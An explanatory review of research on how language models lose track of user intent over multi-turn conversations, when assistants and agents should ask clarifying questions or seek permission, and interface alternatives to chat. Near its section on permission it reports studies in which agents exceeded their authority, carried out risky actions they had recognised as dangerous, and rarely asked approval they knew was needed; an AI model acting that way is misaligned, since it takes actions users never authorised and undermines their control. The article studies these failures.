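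Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times per model. They defined *aptitude* as the 90th-percentile score, roughly what the model achieves when things go well, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same task. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation happened to go.

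The effect does not seem to come from cutting the instruction into unnaturally small pieces, since two shards were enough to produce it in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Answering too early may be a better explanation. On programming and arithmetic tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, but answers also tended to grow longer over the conversation, as if the models were patching their first attempt instead of starting again. However, in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which added document retrieval to sharded conversations, 40.7% of the model's replies asked for clarification, almost as many as the 44.2% that attempted an answer.

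These figures are from 2025, and some newer models do better. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared complete and sharded instructions on the same six kinds of task. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 19.3 points lower with sharded instructions than with complete ones, Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 lower and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 lower.

### When the user considers a change and drops it

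In a sharded conversation, everything the user says remains true, but real users also change their minds, or consider it and decide against it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, Intent-Eval, to test how models handle both cases. It adapts 414 of the sharded tasks: 103 in arithmetic, 100 in programming, 107 in database queries and 104 in "actions", where the model must write the correct calls to software tools.

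In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the user asks for the total cost. Chen and colleagues ran each task as an ordinary sharded conversation (Original) and in three versions that add two user messages. In Neutral, the user asks two questions about a requirement, such as why the number of bags matters, without changing it. In Revised, the user suggests two bags instead and then accepts the change. In Retained, the user makes the same suggestion and then rejects it. The benchmark scores only the final answer.

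| Condition | Correct answer for the onions | Mean accuracy, one message | Mean accuracy, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $300 | 91.73% | 55.43% |
| Neutral | $300 | not tested | 51.00% |
| Revised | $150 | 85.11% | 49.88% |
| Retained | $300 | 84.21% | 47.37% |

The means cover eight models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Spreading the task over several turns had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 36.30 points. Compared with this ordinary conversation, adding two neutral questions lowered accuracy by a further 4.43 points, and adding a rejected change lowered it by 8.06. But a rejected change also adds two messages, so the fairer comparison is with Neutral, and the rejection itself then accounts for 3.63 points. An accepted change reduced accuracy by only 1.12 points more than the neutral questions did.

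Averaging the published scores by task type shows that the neutral questions lowered scores by 12 points in programming but did not lower them in database queries. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, lost between 22 and 31 points in programming, while the other five changed by five points or less. The requirement discussed in the programming tasks was the function's name, and a program with the wrong name fails even if it otherwise works. The average of 4.43 is therefore a poor predictor of how a few neutral questions will affect a particular model.

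Programming also produced the best results. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored at least 85% in all four multi-turn conditions, and neither came close to that on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute the high programming scores to recent progress in conversational coding.

Chen and colleagues diagnose "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, in which models treat something as a requirement because it came up in the conversation, even after the user has rejected or replaced it. In one task, Jairus earns $0.80 per job and Jenny earns $0.50, and the user asks how much more Jairus earns from 20 jobs. The user had proposed $0.90 for Jairus and then rejected it, but GPT-5.6 Luna used that rate and answered $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite error, keeping the old figure when the user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of a paycheck.

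To see how common this was, they looked at tasks that a model got right in the ordinary conversation but wrong after a proposed change. Across ten models, 59.63% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content, and 30.97% of those after an acceptance contained the old requirement. The automatic check counted any mention in the final response, even in an explanation, so it may have included some answers that didn't use the dropped value. The diagnosis probably explains many of the errors after a rejection, but it leaves around 40% of them unexplained, along with most of the errors after an acceptance.

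Repeated changes of mind made accuracy worse. With four smaller models, four rounds of proposing and rejecting a change lowered accuracy by 20.77 points, compared with 8.13 for four rounds of neutral questions. If the team leader suggests giving Mara until Monday, then until Tuesday, and finally keeps Friday, he should check the date in the letter.

### Two suspicious sets of scores

In the ordinary conversation, five of the eight models solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks, about 42%, though all five had scored above 92% with a single message. The five include Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. Such close scores from such different models are a reason to suspect a problem with the test.

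The appendices of Chen and colleagues rule out some simple faults, though they do not explain the cluster. In a manual inspection across all four task types, 98.6% of the simulated user's informative messages conveyed what they should. The shards also seem sound. Intent-Eval's single-message test uses the original wording instead of the combined shards, but when Laban and Hayashi tested combined shards, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 94.9% of their database tasks correctly. Further training raised Gemma's score to 64.49%, so 42% is not a hard ceiling.

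The scoring rule may be part of the explanation. Intent-Eval compares the result of the model's query with that of a reference query, so a query that finds the right employees but adds an unwanted column would presumably fail. A model that keeps extending an earlier query could easily make that mistake. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the strong models all failed the same tasks, which would suggest a common cause of this kind.

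Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall score with a single message, but in conversation it had the highest score of the eight models on tool calls, at 55.77%, compared with 41.35% for GPT-5.6 Luna. This may be because many tool-call tasks require several calls, and the benchmark expects all of them in the final reply. A model that has already made two of three calls might reasonably make only the third, and fail. If this guess is right, part of the measured loss comes from a misunderstanding about what the final reply should contain.

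The main result still holds despite these caveats, but the size of the drop is less certain than the decimals suggest. Without the database tasks, the average drop from one message to several turns would shrink from 36 points to about 31.

### Unreliable models or misread users?

Laban and Hayashi concluded that the models were at fault, and asked developers to make them as reliable in conversation as with a single message. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them. In their view, an early guess is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness. The problem arises, they say, when the user ignores the guess and adds the next detail, and the model takes this as approval.

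They divide a model's performance into two parts:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. P(response | intent) reflects how well the model carries out a known intent, and P(intent | conversation) reflects how well it infers that intent from what the user has said. A model that is excellent at carrying out intents can still fail because it has inferred the wrong one. Liu and colleagues argue that bigger models and better training alone cannot fix this, because the user's words leave information out.

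That holds for a single incomplete request such as "tell Mara nicely". It doesn't fit sharded conversations well, because the simulated user has stated everything by the last turn. As further evidence, Liu and colleagues say that strong and weak models lose a similar share of their performance, which they put at about 60%. In Laban and Hayashi's results, however, models keep roughly 60% of their performance. Chen and colleagues also later showed that training does help.

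A third possible cause of the lower scores is the model's own earlier replies. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, compared with a loss of 13.7 to 22.4 points from sharding, which suggests that the earlier replies were not the main cause. Shorter context did not explain the gain, because in a subset of 264 conversations, filler as long as the original replies worked just as well as the single word.

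The average change was small, but the effects on particular kinds of task were large in both directions. Blanking the model's earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points for tool calls and lowered them by 13.3 for programming. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 50.9% of the failures into successes but 14.7% of the successes into failures. So the earlier replies contain useful work as well as mistakes, and deleting them all is a crude remedy.

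Li and colleagues then blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Where answers were either right or wrong, blanking a single reply turned failure into success in 48.4% of the conversations. Some of these reversals may be luck, because the conversations had all failed to begin with, so the outcome could only stay the same or improve, and the researchers tried about six replies in each. When they repeated 60 of the most influential changes twice more, only 71.7% had the same kind of effect every time.

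The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Unreliability describes the variation in scores, and a failure to infer intent could cause that variation. The best-supported explanation is that models have trouble separating the current requirements from the rest of the conversation. This is a weakness of the models, but people can work around it.

### Restating, rewriting and retraining

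The most direct remedy is to put all the requirements in one place. Two of the studies tried versions of this with GPT-4o-mini on the same four kinds of task, though with somewhat different simulations:

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Study | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The complete instruction in one message | Laban and Hayashi | 86.8 |
| All the shards in one new message | Laban and Hayashi | 84.4 |
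| The sharded conversation | Laban and Hayashi | 50.4 |
| The conversation, with each message repeating all earlier shards | Laban and Hayashi | 61.8 |
| The conversation, with all shards repeated at the end | Laban and Hayashi | 66.5 |
| The sharded conversation | Liu and colleagues | 53.6 |
| The conversation with a summary | Liu and colleagues | 54.7 |
| The conversation with a memory tool, Mem0 | Liu and colleagues | 56.5 |
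| A request rewritten by a mediator | Liu and colleagues | 73.9 |

The score was 66.5 when all the shards were repeated at the end of the old conversation and 84.4 when they were sent in a new one. The requirements are the same, so leaving the old conversation in view appears to lower the score by nearly 18 points. For GPT-4o, the difference was 14 points. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new conversation. This also lets the user correct the list, as an editable specification would.

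A language model called a mediator automates this step by rewriting the conversation as one complete request, which a second model carries out. To guide the mediator, Liu and colleagues had another model compare a few failed conversations with the complete versions of the same tasks and derive rules for rewriting. The mediator raised average scores by 20.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 24.1 for GPT-5.2 and 21.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, recovering about three fifths of the points each model had lost.

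Liu and colleagues present the mediator as a way to learn how a particular user talks, but the example rules they publish would apply to any user: collect the details the user gave, ignore the AI's replies, drop conversational filler and state the question at the end. The gains therefore show that tidying up a conversation works, but provide little evidence about whether a system can learn one person's habits.

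The third remedy changes the model. Chen and colleagues made two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives one complete message containing only the requirements still in force, so if the user has accepted 2 bags of onions instead of 4, the message mentions only the 2. The student receives the whole conversation and writes an answer. At each word or piece of a word in that answer, training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next one, and adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After training, the student answers without the teacher.

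Across four small and medium-sized models, this raised mean accuracy in the four multi-turn conditions from 40.31% to 51.12%, compared with 47.39% for ordinary training on the teacher's correct answers. But on rejected changes, the case that motivated the study, the new method did no better than ordinary training (38.57% against 39.13%). Even in the ordinary conversation, the trained models reached only 59.42%, while the untrained ones averaged about 85% with a single message.

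### What simulated users cannot show

None of these studies used real users in its main experiments. Chen and colleagues told their simulated user to be lazy, to reveal one detail at a time and to ignore whatever the model had calculated or guessed. A real person who had just rejected $0.90 might well object to seeing it in the answer, and the model might then get it right. The scripted decisions are also stilted, since few people would say "Authorize that adjustment" to approve a change to a car payment.

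Laban and Hayashi think their simulation *understates* the problem, because the model always has all the information by the end, and the simulated users never misunderstand a term or give up in frustration. They cite another team's study in which hired annotators, asked to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface, passed on everything only 34% of the time. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody can say which is larger without comparable experiments on people. The replayed conversations in the work by Li and colleagues have a related weakness, because the user's messages stay fixed when the model's replies change, although a person would often have written something else after a different reply.

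The simulated users also know what they want from the start, and even their changes of mind are scripted. In the terms used earlier, their missing details are underexpressed, never indeterminate. Every task in Intent-Eval has an answer that a program can check, which excludes questions with no reference answer, such as how gentle a letter to Mara should be.

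## Asking before acting

A system can often learn what a request leaves out by asking clarifying questions about the person's intent before or while it acts. Each question takes some of the person's time, and a team leader who had to answer ten of them would do better to write to Mara himself. The system therefore needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

Let p be the chance that the system's preferred reading of a request is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and Q the cost of the question. If the answer is certain to settle the matter, the system should ask when

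p × C > Q

The more likely reading of "tell Mara nicely" had an 18% chance of being wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the team leader needs ten minutes to correct a wrong letter and half a minute to read and answer a question. If the system writes the letter without asking, he loses 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 minutes on average, so the system should ask. If the chance of error were 4%, he would lose 0.4 minutes on average, and the system should just write the letter. The break-even point is 5%.

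The ten-minute estimate applies only if he reads the draft and notices the mistake. If the system sends the letter itself, he can't take it back, and he might spend two hours repairing things with Mara if it's wrong. Even a 4% chance of error then means an average loss of 4.8 minutes, almost ten times as long as the question takes, and the break-even point falls to about 0.4%. Some damage can't sensibly be measured in minutes. But the system can also write the draft without asking and check with him only before sending anything.

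Answers don't always settle the matter, either. If only a quarter of them did, the question about Mara would save 0.45 minutes on average instead of 1.8, and would no longer be worth asking.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

The rule is a simple case of one from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). At the time, some researchers wanted to build software agents that acted on the user's behalf, while others preferred to improve direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects and controls instead of describing the action in words. Horvitz, then at Microsoft, wanted to combine the two, and considered poor guesses about users' goals one of the main problems with agents.

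His test system, LookOut, worked alongside the mail program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used the message's text to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. The value of each option depends on whether the user wants an appointment. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

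| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The expected value of an option is the average of its two values, weighted by the probability of each case. With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 87.5%, and fill in the appointment if it is above 87.5%. The upper threshold comes from the same rule as in the letter to Mara. Acting without asking loses 0.8 when the user didn't want an appointment, and asking loses 0.1, so asking is better when the chance of being wrong exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. The lower threshold matters for systems that offer unrequested help.

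Both thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, doing nothing is worse, so the system should act at a lower probability. LookOut let users set the values or set the thresholds directly. It also waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because users took more time to read them, and it withdrew a question if the user ignored it.

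Horvitz also designed LookOut to do less when it was unsure. If it could not work out a meeting's date and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. The paper explains this design but does not test whether it helped people more than simpler rules would have.

A language model has difficulty estimating p. LookOut only had to estimate the probability of one kind of goal, and it learned to do so from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. A general assistant has no fixed list of goals, and Richter and Papadakis showed that its own consistency is a poor guide to p.

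### Choosing what to ask

Even when a question is worthwhile, the system has to choose one. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it can be expected to bring:

value of a question = expected quality of the best result after the answer − expected quality of the best result without it

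An assistant's uncertainty makes a question valuable only if the answer matters to the user. In their example, a user requests a picture of a family having breakfast, and the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. Likewise, asking the team leader how to greet Mara has no value, because he doesn't mind.

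The form of a question also affects how easy it is to answer. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, an early test of having a language model ask the questions, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 three forms to use. An open question, such as "What should Mara do after reading this?", can bring out almost anything but may take some thought to answer. A yes-or-no question, such as "Will anyone besides Mara read it?", is easier to answer but covers less. The third form gives the person an example case to judge. The system might ask whether the letter should still insist on Friday if Mara has been ill, a situation the team leader may not have considered.

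The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles people would like to read, when, if ever, it is right to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept as valid. Some participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles, two further groups labelled examples instead. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from what they had told it. The researchers measured the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answers and tracked how fast it rose from minute to minute.

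Answers to GPT-4's questions were often more informative than the paragraphs or the labels. Participants also reported that answering took less effort and that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. This last result suggests that a question can help people form a view as well as express one. But GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions, so the study shows which answers were useful to GPT-4. Different answers might have been more useful to another model or a human assistant.

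### Training models to ask better questions

Li and colleagues only prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions. Several later methods train models to ask them, usually by rewarding the models when conversations with simulated users end well. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details in each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, which could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what was asked. The model then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of hidden details it included.

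With one question allowed for each hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%. Training therefore improved the model's questions, with little change in how well it guessed the details without them.

Deciding when to stop asking was harder for the trained models. When they could choose how many questions to ask, they asked fewer than there were hidden details and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. This is not very surprising, because their training had always set the number of questions.

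The researchers then tested the model on 76 people. In each of six rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished sooner (440 seconds against 534). But each exchange with the trained model was longer, so they read and wrote more words in total. Answering the questions raised the generated pictures' similarity to the photograph by 0.0160 with the trained model and by 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a scale where identical pictures score 1.

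The trained model's gain is nearly double that of its untrained version, but both are small, and the study did not measure whether people preferred the result. The untrained version was also the only comparison, and it recovered little even when it could ask one question per detail. A larger model with a good prompt might have been a stronger baseline.

### How often agents ask, and when

The timing of a question matters more for agents, which may take dozens of actions before the user sees anything. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models the same seven office tasks, each missing some information, and a tool for questioning a simulated user. Each model completed 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question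 came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively.

The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh because every task was missing a detail, although agents could complete some tasks without it. GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude but succeeded less often, in 3% of its sessions compared with Claude's 11%. Both rates are so low that the tasks may have been too hard for questions to make much difference.

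Gulati and colleagues tested how the usefulness of an answer depends on when it arrives. They switched off the question tool and supplied the missing information themselves at a fixed point in the work. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two of their three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real programs.

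| Missing detail | Known from the start | Given at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
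| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal a tenth of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it 30% of the way through lost about three quarters of the benefit. Gulati and colleagues explain that these tasks are short and usually have one correct approach, so a wrong first choice spoils most of the work. They conclude that missing inputs, such as which data source to use, can wait until about halfway. This holds on SWE-Bench Pro, but on MCP-Atlas an input supplied at 30% or 50% raised the success rate by only three points.

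The abstract also claims that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none. The results mostly don't support this. Late clarification was associated with lower success on MCP-Atlas, but in all the SWE-Bench Pro rows above, even an answer at 90% was better than no answer. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the small differences may be chance. On the third benchmark, the office tasks, even agents with complete instructions succeeded in at most 29% of cases, and timing made little visible difference.

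Agents also waste work when answers come late. When the answer came 10% of the way through the office tasks, all of the agent's earlier actions also appeared in runs with complete instructions, but when it came 90% of the way through, 21.7% of them did not. Some of those actions may still have given the agent useful information, so the true waste is probably lower.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask about the right things. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints of each ambiguous or missing. They combined five models with four harnesses, which are the programs that supply a model with context and run its tools. With three attempts at each task, this came to 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task and kept to the original constraints, including any that the request no longer mentioned.

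| Request | Completed the task | Kept the constraints | Both | Both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
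| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. The last column shows estimated results if someone had. For each run in which the agent asked a question, the estimate substitutes the same system's average result on the complete request. This is optimistic because it assumes that the answer to one question supplies everything the request left out.

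The estimates also roughly indicate how often agents asked. No run succeeded with a constraint missing, so the 3.2-point gain must come entirely from runs in which the agent asked. About three quarters of those would have succeeded with complete information, so agents asked in only about 4% of runs. By the same reasoning, they asked in about a third of runs when the goal was missing. An agent gets stuck without a goal, but it can carry on without knowing a rule and break it.

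Agents violated ambiguous constraints in more than half of the runs. The request did mention these constraints, so it is a little fairer to blame agents for breaking them than for breaking rules that nobody told them. The estimated gain from asking was no larger for ambiguous constraints than for unstated ones. These agents seem to ask mainly when they can't continue, rather than when a mistake would be serious, as the rule requires.

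How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents running in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Developers can therefore change how often an agent asks without retraining its model.

### Missing information and missing permission

An agent can know enough to write a letter to Mara without knowing whether it may send it. It might ask "Which flaw should I mention?" to get information, then "May I send this now?" to get permission. In *Intent by Discovery*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen says a usable intent includes the desired outcome, the constraints and a *delegation boundary*, which defines what the system is allowed to do. "Plan my Chicago trip", for example, doesn't specify whether the system may buy the tickets or only prepare options.

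*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on this distinction with 156 short scenarios. In each, the model saw an instruction and a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. In one pair, the user wants to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The proposed action in one version moves a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other deletes it permanently.

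Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The ask-or-act rule predicts a decrease. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which would worry a team leader who mainly cares about Mara's standing with her colleagues. However, each feature had only 12 pairs, and 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

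Models asked much less when they had to do the work themselves. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and an option to question the user, but did not show them the proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its earlier judgements on these scenarios, but asked the user anything in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%, and every other model also asked less. Models can apparently recognise that an action needs approval and still not seek it. But the two tests differed in several ways, and in the second a model may never have considered the action it was shown in the first. The research agents that Wen and colleagues studied also seldom asked about the gaps they noticed.

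It is also hard to say how often a model *should* ask. Pochampally used three computer science students as the standard, and they were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. When the instruction no longer covered the proposed action, the students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, while every model became at least 78 percentage points less likely to act. People also differ in how much initiative they want from an assistant, and the ask-or-act rule doesn't account for this. A team leader might want to approve every letter sent in his name, even if the system predicts with 99% confidence that he would say yes.

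The team leader can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating the rule himself. The three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice in 97.3% to 100% of cases when they had a written policy for when to act and when to ask. In AM-Bench, agents followed the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the request stated them explicitly. An instruction such as "Show me the draft and don't send it" takes a few seconds to write, and the agent then doesn't have to ask whether to send the draft.

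For long tasks, Nielsen recommends that the system ask its questions at the start and then present a "run contract" with the expected time, a cost limit, a definition of finished work, and firm boundaries such as not emailing outsiders. He would also let an agent earn permissions in stages, at first only to draft, then to take low-risk actions, and later to take riskier ones. These proposals are sensible, but he does not test them.

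An agent can also understand a limit and still exceed it. Pochampally cites research in which agents recognised a command as dangerous when asked directly, but still carried out risky actions while working. He also cites the benchmark AuthorizationBench, on which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Agents that asked the user first did this less often, but asking only helps if the agent abides by the answer.

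### Interruptions and undecided users

An obvious objection to clarifying questions is that they interrupt people. The team leader probably needs about half a minute to answer a question that appears just after he has typed his request. If it appears an hour later, when he is in a meeting, he has to remember what the letter was about and then catch up with the discussion. Once the interruption takes more than 1.8 minutes in total, the question uses more time than it saves on average, even with an 18% chance of error. Gulati and colleagues cite two older studies of interrupted work, which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task and that recovering from a badly timed one takes effort.

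This is a reason to ask early, but an agent that asks before looking around will ask for things it could have found out itself. If the system can open Mara's report, it may see that the recommendation doesn't follow from the figures. It makes sense for an agent to read what it can first, then ask about whatever is still unclear before doing work that depends on the answer. It is less certain how many questions people will put up with. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants could answer up to 15 questions per round but typically stopped after three, even though they were promised a bonus for good results.

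The other objection is that people can't answer questions about things they haven't decided. The participants in that study had the target photograph in front of them throughout, so every question had an answer. The researchers acknowledge that real preferences are often uncertain or still changing. If the system asks the team leader about a detail they haven't decided, such as how to protect Mara's standing, it may get only a hurried guess.

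Asking can still help someone in this position, since some participants told Li and colleagues that the questions had raised new considerations. He would probably find a concrete case easier to judge than an open question about tone, and a choice between two drafted openings may be easier still.

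## Controls, templates and editable specifications

The team leader can choose between two drafted openings more easily than he can answer a question about tone, because he only has to recognise the one he wants. With a blank text box, he has to recall which details matter, guess which of them the system can act on, and find the words for them.

In the essay *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, the designer Amelia Wattenberger compares the chat box with a pair of gloves. A glove's shape shows where the hand goes, and its material shows whether it protects against cuts or chemicals. A chat box shows only that the user should type something, and looks the same as a search box or a credit card field. Users can learn by trial and error which prompts work, but each has to do so separately, when the designer could have built that knowledge into the interface. Her team's prototype for answering questions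 about technical documentation has a few sliders, which save a newcomer or a developer in a hurry from explaining their situation in every question.

### Shneiderman's control panel

Shneiderman (2026), who coined the term "direct manipulation", proposes a similar remedy in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, which is to put a panel of options next to the prompt. The user still types a request first. Below it are four lists, headed Goal, Style, Tone and Format, each with a few entries to tick and a button for more. The tones range from "authoritative" to "flowery", and the formats include a table and a sonnet. After seeing the result, the user can reword the request or choose from further panels suited to their needs. AI could set the defaults and recommend options.

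The paper reports no user test. Shneiderman relies instead on the principle that recognition is easier than recall, and on the success of such panels on sites for booking restaurants, flights and hotels. But the designers of a booking site can list in advance what a booking consists of, and nobody has such a list for letters to Mara. Ticking "empathetic" would help the team leader with the tone, which he found hard to put into words, but no entry covers the flaw in her report, so he would still have to remember to type it.

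Shneiderman also says that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. That is a good reason to show them, though he gives no figures for how many people would use them. He quotes the information scientist Chirag Shah, who suggests a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window.

### The case for language and agents

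Shneiderman was already having this argument in 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes argued that computers were becoming too complex for people to operate every function themselves, and that software agents should take over some of the work. Shneiderman also quotes a more recent case for agents by the search researcher Ryen White. White calls natural language "an expressive and powerful means" of communicating intentions, and expects agents to break large tasks into smaller ones so that people don't have to.

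Both of White's points have some merit. Language can express requests that no designer foresaw. A restaurant site, for example, has fields for the date and the number of guests, but none for requesting a table where a deaf guest can see everyone's face. Also, a panel for each part of a task helps only people who already know what the parts are.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Shneiderman keeps the text box, and White wrote to him after the conference that a key question was how to keep people in control and learning. They differ more over the idea of an agent. Shneiderman thinks only people have intentions, and he wants an interface that doesn't suggest a human-like partner. Shah objected that calling AI "just a tool" may understate the stakes, because a hammer does not change what its users believe they know. Experiments can test whether particular controls help people get what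 they want, but they would not settle this disagreement.

### Pointing, dragging and choosing a tone

Suppose the letter to Mara is fine except for one harsh sentence. In a chat, the team leader has to describe the sentence, say how to change it and ask the model to leave the rest alone. With the interface in *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023), he would select the sentence and type "gentler". The model receives the sentence, the instruction, and the rest of the letter with a gap where the sentence was. It returns only a new sentence, which the interface puts in the gap, so the rest of the letter can't change.

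Users can also drag objects into a prompt. Someone drawing a flower can type "draw a black line from here to there", then drag a petal onto the word "here" and a point from the canvas onto "there". The interface gives the model the petal's identifier in the drawing's code and the point's coordinates. Each finished prompt becomes a button, so the team leader could apply "gentler" to a second sentence without retyping it. An undo button reverses any change.

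*Textoshop* (Masson, Kim and Chevalier, 2024) borrows more controls from drawing software. Users shorten a passage by dragging its right-hand edge, and can drop one passage onto another to merge the two or to remove the ideas they share. A tone picker works like a colour picker, with three sliders from 0 to 10 that set the formality, sentiment and complexity of the selected text. This gives 11³ = 1,331 possible tones.

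Textoshop turns each of these actions into prompts for GPT-4o. The model did not reliably produce the requested number of words, so the resizing tool generates eight versions of slightly different lengths and picks the combination of sentences closest to the requested length. Shortening can still change the meaning. To limit this, Textoshop keeps the original sentence and starts from it again if the user makes the text longer.

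Each tool's study had 12 participants, who used both the new interface and a copy of ChatGPT's. In the Textoshop study, they also had an ordinary text editor and could use any other software they liked.

| Average | DirectGPT | Chat | Textoshop | Text editor and chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 56 s | 1 min 57 s | 2 min 23 s | 3 min 19 s |
| Prompts per task | 1.90 | 3.67 | 0 | 2.7 |
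| Length of a prompt | 6 words | 20 words | – | 269 characters |
| Participants' rating of their result (1–5) | 4.84 | 3.89 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Usability score (0–100) | 92 | 53 | 90 | 69 |

Participants worked faster with both tools and were happier with their results, but no one else judged the quality. DirectGPT raised ratings by 1.58 points for literary text and 1.17 for drawings, but by only 0.10 for code, a difference that may be due to chance. Participants explained that they could easily describe a place in a program, for example as "the first inner for loop", but not a place in a long text.

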